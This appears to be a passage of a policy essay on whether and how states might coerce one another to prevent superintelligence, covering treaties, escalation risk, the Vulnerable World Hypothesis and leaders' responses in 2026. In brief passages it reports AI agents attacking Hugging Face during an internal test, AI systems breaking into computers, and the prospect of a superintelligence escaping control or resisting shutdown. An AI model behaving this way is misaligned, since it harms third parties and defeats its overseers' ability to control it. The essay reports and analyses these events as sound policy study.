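A state could also attack in an extreme emergency without claiming a legal right to do so. Gill suggests that states have tolerated some uses of force with no clear legal basis, including the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999, and perhaps Israel's attack on the Syrian reactor in 2007. In each case a negotiated settlement was virtually impossible and the attacker used limited force. A leader who followed these examples would leave the rule against force intact and have to defend a single decision on its facts. That is better than stretching self-defence to cover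 preventive war, but it can't deter anyone in advance, because a public promise to use unlawful force in an emergency would itself be an illegal threat.

### What a treaty could change

If states agreed beforehand on what would trigger force, an attacker could not justify itself by citing its fears alone. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the attacker would need credible evidence of forbidden work, and inspectors could check compliance with the computing limits. Members would also agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defends making these rules explicit partly because that helps prevent misuse.

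African Union members accepted something similar in their founding treaty of 2000, which lets the union intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. However, the members' leaders must make that decision together, whereas MIRI's draft lets a single member decide to attack. Lawyers also dispute whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government objects at the time of the attack.

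For countries that never joined, the treaty changes much less. A treaty can't remove the rights of a state outside it, and if it conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails. Article XII therefore claims a right of self-defence against non-members, which depends on the weak argument that research is an armed attack. After the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill, governments agreed a convention in 1969 that lets coastal states act against ships threatening them with serious pollution, normally after consulting the country where the ship is registered. But that convention covers accidents on the high seas, and no similar agreement lets one country bomb another's factories to prevent a possible accident.

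The Security Council could fill this gap if the United States and China joined the treaty and Russia, Britain and France didn't object. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could make the limits on AI binding on every state, and the Council could later authorise force against a country that broke them. Smaller states would reasonably complain that the five permanent members could still veto any action against themselves.

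The draft could partly answer the objection about abuse by requiring independent inspectors to confirm a violation before any attack and letting a majority of members block the attack. These safeguards would make the use of force more legitimate, but they would also give the target time to move its chips, copy its models or finish the training run. The draft's exemption for emergencies avoids this delay by leaving the decision to the government that is most afraid.

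## Could coercion increase the danger it is meant to reduce?

Coercion could leave the world in more danger even if it broke no law and stopped its target. Sanctions or threats might start a war, drive research into secret laboratories, or convince governments that they must build superintelligence first. Premise 6, that pressure prevents more harm than it causes, depends on a few quantities nobody can measure.

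### An illustrative calculation

The simple arithmetic for premise 6 treated a war and an AI catastrophe as equally bad. Most people would probably survive a great-power war, so suppose it is 0.3 times as bad as extinction. Suppose also that pressure cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by a fifth, from 10 to 8 per cent. The policy would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of such a war by more than about 6.7 percentage points (2 / 0.3). These inputs are illustrative.

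| What changes | AI risk removed (points) | Added war risk that cancels the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| AI catastrophe is 1% likely | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| AI catastrophe is 50% likely | 10.0 | 33.3 |
| Pressure removes half the AI risk | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| Pressure removes a twentieth of it | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| War counts as much as extinction | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| War counts 0.05 as much | 2.0 | 40.0 |
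| Pressure raises the AI risk by a tenth | −1.0 | None: the policy fails even without a war |

The assumed chance of an AI catastrophe greatly affects the result, because published estimates differ by far more than the range in the table. The last row shows that if pressure makes an AI catastrophe more likely, the policy is a mistake however small the risk of war. The objection that pressure would speed up the race is therefore more damaging, if correct, than the objection that it might start a war.

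### From a warning to a crash programme

Political scientists call it securitisation when leaders persuade people that an issue is a matter of national survival, which makes secrecy, emergency spending and force easier to justify. Supporters of a ban want leaders to see superintelligence this way, but they can't control what leaders conclude. A defence minister who hears that superintelligence could overpower every army may decide to build it.

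In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to try. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a related effect, the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which every government professes support for responsible AI but postpones or weakens limits to stay ahead.

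*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that helps show when alarm leads to restraint. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Pausing becomes more attractive as the harm from losing control rises, and less attractive as the winner's advantage grows. Greater certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence also encourages racing. Restraint is hardest when the two states are nearly level, because either could win by cutting corners.

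Campaigners often say that superintelligence is near, that it would give whoever builds it total dominance, and that nobody could control it. In this model, believing the first two claims makes states more likely to race, and only believing the third makes them more likely to pause. A minister who believes all three might choose either, but one who believes only the first two will race.

Supporters can fairly reply that governments also treated nuclear weapons as a security matter, and that arms control followed. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 partly to a taboo against using them. American officials seriously considered using them in Korea in 1953 but hardly considered it in the Gulf War of 1991. However, the taboo took decades to develop, and governments built tens of thousands of warheads in the meantime.

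Governments could reduce the danger by treating only specific activities as threats, such as AI systems redesigning themselves without human help. If they treat every Chinese or American advance in AI as a threat, even a new chatbot gives them a reason to race.

### Would a race defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind an American crash programme and argue that these assumptions make the programme a bad idea. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival.

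If both are true, China has good reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know how close the project was, or expected to win the race itself. If China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, it wouldn't be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. China is unlikely to be unaware of how close the project is, because the project would need enormous data centres. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Spying creates a similar problem, because China could erase the American lead by stealing the research, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

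An American project that survived all this would still have to control the superintelligence it built. A decisive lead probably requires extremely fast progress, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control. If the project did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over China, and the United States might cease to be a democracy.

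The argument works well against people who accept both assumptions. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring only modest military benefits can reject both the race and this argument against it. Others want to race for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China wouldn't attack first and that Washington would choose to slow down once it was ahead.

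The argument is also a problem for supporters of coercion, because if fear of a rival's superintelligence can drive a rational state to war, threats that increase its fear are dangerous. Katzke and Futerman contrast their view with Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes. They think a treaty would need little enforcement, because the prospect of conflict might be enough to stop leaders once they understood how dangerous a race was. That may be true of leaders who share this belief, but a holdout by definition doesn't act on it.

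### Research behind closed doors

After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq moved its nuclear work into secret sites. A government whose AI companies faced sanctions or sabotage could likewise move their work into secret military laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) warns that military secrecy would prevent the open research and wide collaboration needed to solve the control problem. Outsiders learned how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face partly because the company let independent investigators in, which a military laboratory would be much less likely to do.

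Commercial laboratories are already secretive, as Anthropic's redactions show, so the loss of openness might be smaller than it first appears. Hidden projects are also usually smaller and slower. If secrecy doubles the chance that a completed system escapes control but halves the chance that the project completes one, the danger from that project stays the same. Secrecy increases the danger only if it harms safety proportionally more than it harms progress, but a rich government might be able to hide a project without slowing it much.

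A target country has less reason to hide its research if it can keep doing some of it legally. This is a reason to let declared data centres stay open under inspection rather than close them all. It is also a reason to apply pressure before the military takes over the research, since generals are unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors.

### War between nuclear powers

Threats of sabotage can escalate, but economic pressure can also lead to war. In the summer of 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, hoping to restrain its expansion in Asia. Japan depended on American oil, and its leaders chose to attack in December rather than withdraw from China or let their reserves run down. An embargo on AI chips is less drastic because no country needs them to feed its people or fuel its navy. But a government that expected AI to determine the balance of power would see the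 embargo as more like the one on oil.

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would raise the chance that a crisis over Taiwan turns into war. A one-sided chip embargo on China might raise it further, because China would have less to lose from a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories if those factories supplied only its rivals.

A leader might accept these risks and find them larger than expected. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and even. At those odds, the risk from a single such crisis would be several times the 6.7-point limit in the calculation. Even at Kennedy's lower figure, a policy could stay within that limit only if its chance of causing such a crisis were less than about one in five.

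But the calculation should count only the war risk that pressure adds. Hendrycks and colleagues expect destabilising advances in AI to raise the odds of a great-power conflict even if no one applies pressure. If the chance of war is 5 per cent without pressure and 8 per cent with it, pressure adds 3 percentage points.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four possible futures. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own, and both work at MIRI and favour a halt. "Bad lock-in" means harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

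| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt looks by far the safest option, but its low rating for war assumes that countries have already agreed to stop. Coercion is mostly a way to get that agreement. If China or the United States refused, reaching a halt could involve the threats in the last row, which Barnett and Scher rate as carrying a high risk of war. They also concede that a halt would be difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy.

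A coalition can limit the added risk by first targeting goods that matter specifically to AI, stating how the target can end the pressure, and ruling out any attempt to change its government. It can also avoid threatening nuclear-armed states with military force, though it would then have few other options if economic pressure failed.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The debate over using strong enforcement to prevent catastrophic technology is older than the campaign against superintelligence. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

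Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that discovered this could try to ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would soon make the same discovery. It could also try to confiscate glass and batteries, but that would require informants, police raids and constant monitoring. He thinks we were lucky that the materials for real nuclear bombs are hard to make.

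Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People also have diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade.

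Bostrom claims that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim to know whether it is true. If it is true, general protection would require much stronger policing and global governance, and for some inventions perhaps constant surveillance of everyone.

Superintelligence fits the hypothesis better than the simple bomb does in one way, because a company trying to make money could cause a catastrophe without anyone wanting one. But as long as frontier AI needs thousands of scarce chips, it is closer to a real nuclear weapon than to one made from a battery, and governments can monitor data centres without monitoring everyone else.

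Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* makes two criticisms. The first is that the urn treats invention as random, when technologies develop from earlier ones in ways that researchers can partly map. Governments could look for black balls in advance and steer research away from them, which would reduce the need for policing later. The second is that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation isn't fixed, and totalitarian policing could create more of them. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist brutalised in the Cultural Revolution invites aliens to invade. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, and mapping the routes to superintelligence is hard when nobody knows which method would produce it.

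Others worry that the enforcers could themselves cause a permanent disaster while trying to prevent one. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects worldwide surveillance partly because it would make permanent totalitarian rule more likely. AI increases this risk by letting a government watch far more people than human police could. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that a world government that faced no outside competitors and used AI to stay in power could last an extremely long time.

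In the forum discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a defender of Bostrom replied that critics often overstate his position. According to the defender, Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary to guard against certain extreme inventions, discusses its dangers, and holds that the case for it strengthens roughly in proportion to the probability that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true. This is a good defence of Bostrom, but it gives a government no estimate of that probability.

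Supporters of a ban can also point out that a race concentrates power. Barnett and Scher rate bad lock-in as a medium risk under a halt and a high risk under an American national project. The danger from a halt would be smaller if inspectors tracked chips rather than people, if several rival states shared control of the monitoring system, and if its powers expired unless legislatures renewed them. However, these limits would also make it easier to hide a small project.

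### What would delay cost?

Roussel and colleagues report that after the Future of Life Institute called for a ban in 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". A worldwide ban would avoid giving China that advantage, but it would still delay innovation. Barnett and Scher also list delayed benefits from AI as a drawback of a halt.

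The harm from delay could be very large. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent 5 per cent of those deaths through better medicine, each year of delay would mean 3 million more deaths. In the base calculation, pressure removes 2 percentage points of extinction risk, which saves 160 million lives on average in a world of eight billion people. About 53 years of delay would cancel that gain. If the chance of extinction is only 1 per cent, about five years would be enough.

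This calculation omits future generations, which would favour delay, and economic growth, which would favour going ahead. It also assumes that only superintelligence could bring the medical benefits. Both ControlAI's ban and MIRI's draft would allow medical AI, though MIRI's limits on training would slow some of it. Governments could make up part of the loss by spending more on specialised medical systems. But people whom a more capable system would have saved would still die, and no government could identify them or compensate their families.

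### Safety as a cover for trade rivalry

A government can describe a policy as a safety measure when it mainly wants to protect its own companies. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect this of the American chip controls, which exempt American developers.

Companies can also use the threat from China as a pretext to avoid safety rules at home. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and gain from looser regulation. Some of them probably believe what they say. But Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government fully committed to winning the race wouldn't do.

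A country might support a ban to help its chip industry and still be right that superintelligence could kill everyone. But its warnings are less convincing when it profits from being believed. The country under pressure then treats compliance as surrender to a competitor, and the pressure reduces the risk less.

The obvious remedy is for the coalition's members to apply the rule at home first. The coalition could also let inspectors from neutral countries decide whether a target has complied, and put any tariff revenue or fines into a fund for poorer members. If a government refused these conditions, others could learn something about its motives.

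### Milder courses

States might hold back without being forced if each could trust the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and race only because each expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

Their example gives each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two figures, which contradicts their text.) If a state is 11 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, the two choices are equally good, and any greater confidence favours restraint. Inspections wouldn't have to be very reliable to provide that much confidence. But if racing alone earns 9 points instead of 2, the state needs to be at least 50 per cent confident, and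 if racing alone earns more than 10, the prisoner's dilemma returns. How reliable inspections must be therefore depends on how much leaders think they would gain by racing alone.

Inspections can also reveal military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often reveals them. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem with superintelligence, because they think a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the economy. Their view was more plausible in 2024, before AI companies' commercial models became so useful for AI research.

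Shared safety standards require less of governments. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that would prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts could start with joint research on detecting deception in AI models. But a standard helps only if the least careful developer adopts it, and a 2020 study found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A standard would also do little good if nobody knew how to control a superintelligence.

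Governments can invest in resilience without anyone else's consent. Leicht's version is meant to protect middle powers, but superpowers could also pay for better disease monitoring, vaccines and secure software. These would help against human misuse and weaker AI systems. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic even about that, because they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. Resilience might only give people a little more time against a superintelligence determined to resist them.

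The same arithmetic can compare these options with pressure. Suppose pressure would remove 20 per cent of the AI risk and add 3 points of war risk. Reciprocal restraint would remove 40 per cent of the AI risk if agreed, but the chance of agreement is one in four, so it would remove 10 per cent on average. It would also reduce war risk by half a point. Shared standards would remove 5 per cent of the AI risk and resilience 2 per cent, and neither would affect war risk. The table gives the net reduction in danger in percentage points of extinction risk, again counting each point of war risk as 0.3 points of extinction risk.

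| Course (illustrative) | If AI catastrophe is 1% likely | If 10% likely | If 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | −0.70 | 1.10 | 9.10 |
| Reciprocal restraint | 0.25 | 1.15 | 5.15 |
| Shared safety standards | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Resilience | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Pressure does badly when the AI risk is small because the risk of war stays the same while the benefit shrinks. When the AI risk is 10 per cent, pressure does about as well as reciprocal restraint, and at higher risks it does better. Different guesses about war or the chance of an agreement would change that threshold, but justifying pressure would still take a higher estimate of AI risk than justifying the milder courses.

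Governments can combine pressure with other approaches, though it may make some of them less effective. A country under embargo is less likely to share safety research or invite foreign experts into its laboratories. That is a reason to try cooperation first, if there is time, and reserve pressure for countries that refuse to cooperate.

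## How have national leaders responded so far, and why have they held back?

During the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Dozens of governments signed appeals for safer AI that autumn, and legislators in two countries proposed banning superintelligence. But no government has openly pressured another not to build superintelligence.

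| Kind of action | Main examples | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | UN speeches; Norway and Finland's call for control | Nothing |
| Voluntary pledge | White House accord; Paris Call | Bad publicity |
| Binding domestic law | EU AI Act; American and British bills to ban superintelligence, neither passed | Fines under the Act; prison under the American bill |
| Condition on trade | Macron's proposal on market access, not adopted | Loss of customers |
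| Coercion of other states | None aimed at superintelligence; American chip controls aim to keep China behind | Loss of chips |

### Speeches and appeals

Shortly before the Assembly's debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He was using "existential" loosely, since inequality is unlikely to kill everyone. Leaders in the debate also had different worries. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Brazil's President Lula attacked the power of a few technology companies, while South Korea's President Lee feared that AI would make countries more unequal. We therefore can't infer from the figure of 135 leaders how many fear extinction.

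In his speech to the Assembly, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Xinhua reported. He repeated this on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. There he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). He has often warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

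Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, took a different view and on 21 September published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They wanted mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed certain thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the signatories only asked UN members to "explore" creating it, and they set no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight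 of frontier AI models* (2026).

By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thought the signatories had chosen the wrong approach. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said that a global agreement would take years, while European law and American laws against hacking could already hold AI companies to account. He expected reckless development to end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies billions in fines. That might work for incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, but it would do less to stop a company that broke no law until its system escaped.

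China's public position is friendlier to international rules than Trump's. In Paris in February 2025, it signed a statement on open and ethical AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*. Later that year, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But the February statement was mainly about access, market concentration and sustainability, so signing it didn't commit China to any limit on frontier models. China has not signed the more recent Paris Call, whose signatories want independent evaluations of those models.

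### What the superpowers have agreed

In September, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The American announcement also included a channel for discussing AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reported that no written statement from their talks included this.

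Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that such limits matter because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The agreement might therefore make an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't restrict what either country's companies build. The incident channel may be more useful for preventing superintelligence, because a government could use it to propose mutual limits.

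### Voluntary pledges

American companies accepted a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety in September, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The Associated Press described this White House accord as a promise by six companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might discover a dangerous project, but a company could ignore the auditor or leave the accord without breaking the law.

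President Emmanuel Macron of France sought a wider agreement. On 9 November he held a meeting with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Governments and companies agreed to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results, and warn each other about serious incidents. Governments also promised whistleblowers a confidential way to report dangers.

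In the one promise that bears directly on loss of control, developers said they would build ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". Shutdown during internal use matters because an intelligence explosion would probably begin inside a company, before the public had access to the model, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. But the signatories left each developer to decide when to shut a model down, and promised outside evaluations only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices".

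*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the Call as too weak. It has no shared risk limits, and neither Google nor Meta has signed it. Macron's office announced no timetable or penalties either, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Supporters can answer that governments need common tests before they can agree on limits, and that a stricter text would have attracted fewer signatures. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could supervise models in different ways. The supporters' defence is reasonable if governments have several years to turn the principles into rules, but they won't have that long if the earliest forecasts for superintelligence are right.

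The number of signatories has changed quickly:

| Source of the count | States or leaders | AI companies or their leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian government, 9 November | 6 states | 10 |
| Dutch government, 10 November | 9 states | 9 |
| UN technology envoy, before the Bridgetown summit | 17 states | 10 |
| Macron, 23 November | 18 heads of state and government | 11 |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Macron's count of 18 is the latest, but it may include two leaders from the same country. Finland's president and prime minister, for example, both signed the September appeal.

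### Laws and bills

The European Union already has binding rules for frontier AI. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't ban training more powerful models.

In the United States, Senator Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further by outlawing superintelligence. Some House members want similar measures. After Alexandr Wang of Meta published his essay on superintelligence in November, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, adding that "it can't wait until 2027".

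It will probably have to wait longer than that. Republicans suffered losses in the November midterm elections, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January, and Trump could veto a ban. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. The elections also gave Congress no clear mandate on AI, and Vice President Vance blamed the losses on the Iran war.

In Britain, campaigners and many legislators support Alex Sobel's bill, but ministers have rejected a ban. A bill from a backbench MP seldom becomes law unless the government gives it time in Parliament. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has chosen to work on international standards instead. He has offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute and plans to put AI high on the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also emphasises what AI could do for people with cancer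 or dementia.

### Could market access become a lever?

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. In a video message, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before selling in a country's market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said a condition of buying a foreign model should be a "kill switch" that would let her government cut it off in an emergency.

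Macron's proposal comes closer than anything else leaders have suggested so far to the economic pressure campaigners want. A company that borrowed billions to build data centres would find it hard to give up European customers. France couldn't impose the condition alone, because it shares a single market and a trade policy with the rest of the EU. If the EU adopted it, Google and Meta would have to choose between accepting the principles and losing sales.

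But the condition would not stop superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted the principles, and both could continue to build more powerful models without breaking them. A military project funded by a government would have even less reason to fear losing foreign customers. The proposal would be more useful as a first step, because officials who could exclude unsafe models would already have the authority and staff to enforce stricter conditions later. For Mottley's version to work, many other governments would need to put the same clause in their contracts, because Barbados is too small a customer to dictate terms.

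The summit produced no such agreement. UN officials had planned no negotiated outcome and expected the United States to send a senior diplomat and China to send experts, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Much of the discussion concerned countries that can't test AI for themselves. High-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents, compared with six in low-income countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres asked governments to write, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

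### Signing appeals while joining the race

Six days after announcing the Paris Call, Macron proposed raising about €50 billion over five years to keep the French company Mistral among the leading developers of frontier models. He also wanted a gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, according to ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026). France has reserved 25 gigawatts of electrical capacity for data centres but had installed only 0.9 by the end of 2025, according to ABC Color's *Macron afirma que Europa debe movilizar sus recursos* (2026).

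On 2 December, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, brought eight large European companies to Paris to cooperate on AI. Macron said Europe could win the race and wanted to, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența" situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. Mistral and ASML promised to develop European computing capacity for advanced models. Jetten had signed the September appeal and the Paris Call. Stubb, who had launched the September appeal, also attended. That evening, Macron's office published a second Paris call, the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (Élysée, 2026).

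These leaders are not necessarily hypocrites, since they never promised to stop frontier AI, and someone can want both a strong European industry and careful testing. But a leader who accepted premise 3, that a project anywhere endangers everyone, would want strict limits on Mistral too.

### Reasons for restraint

The simplest explanation is that leaders don't believe superintelligence could kill everyone. Trump's description of AI as almost completely good suggests this, as does the British emphasis on medicine. But leaders do take some loss of control seriously. The Paris Call's signatories listed it among the risks evaluators should examine, and the September appeal mentioned AI systems that had broken into real computers. Many leaders may think of loss of control as something like a serious cyberattack, which calls for testing and incident reports but not an embargo on an ally.

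Free-riding could hold back even leaders who fear a catastrophe. If pressure makes one less likely, the whole world benefits, but the countries that apply it suffer the retaliation. Norway, for example, has about 5.6 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, so it would receive less than 0.1 per cent of the protection. Free-riding may also help explain why appeals are popular, since signing one carries almost no risk. It is a weaker explanation for the United States, which could greatly reduce the danger by regulating companies within its own borders.

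Allies of the United States have another reason not to pressure it, which is that they depend on its technology. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reports that Europeans worried more about this dependence after an American order in June cut off foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. In Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026), Macron admitted that it is very difficult to make progress without TSMC and Nvidia. European leaders are responding to their dependence by trying to build more AI themselves, which draws them into the race.

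Fear of a rival is the reason for holding back with the most direct evidence, because leaders admit to it. Trump worries that rules would help China, and Macron says Europe has to compete to avoid becoming a consumer of American and Chinese products. Leaders may also have private reasons, but their spending is consistent with the one they give in public.

Companies have many chances to influence the rules. Those that signed the Paris Call took part in the discussions that produced it, and its wording leaves their existing testing arrangements largely unchanged. At Bridgetown, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but that its spread also needed to speed up. In June, Macron's plans relied heavily on a promise by the Japanese investor SoftBank to spend up to €75 billion on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*).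 This doesn't prove that companies wrote the policy. The industry is also divided. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for slower development, while those of Nvidia and Meta favoured continuing quickly. Trump did not do what the first group asked.

Short terms of office only partly explain why leaders have held back. Macron leaves in May 2027 and Guterres at the end of 2026, so neither will be in power to complete a treaty. But Macron supports investments whose benefits would come long after he leaves. His office expects the projects announced on 2 December to add as much as €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030 to 2035. A short term therefore can't be the main reason he doesn't support a ban.

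### What voters want

The public seems more willing than its leaders to restrict superintelligence, though poll results depend on the question asked. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI at all or until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent preferred fast development without regulation. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, 60 per cent supported outlawing AI smarter than humans.

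Campaign groups paid for both polls. The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on AI, asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Half were more concerned and 10 per cent more excited. This supports the general picture of public concern, but someone can be concerned about jobs or false information without having thought about superintelligence.

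All three polls came before the attack on Hugging Face, so opinion may have hardened since. More importantly, they measured what people preferred, not how much they cared. A voter who supports a ban may still choose a candidate because of food prices. The polls also didn't measure whether people would accept sanctions on an ally, more expensive technology or a risk of war. They suggest that a domestic ban could be popular, but offer little evidence of support for coercion abroad.

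### Disbelief or paralysis?

Inaction is weak evidence that a leader doubts the warnings, because many other things can cause it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a leader believes the warnings. Suppose also that a leader who believes them would apply no pressure 70 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't would apply none 95 per cent of the time. After seeing no pressure, the observer should lower the estimate only to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42 per cent.

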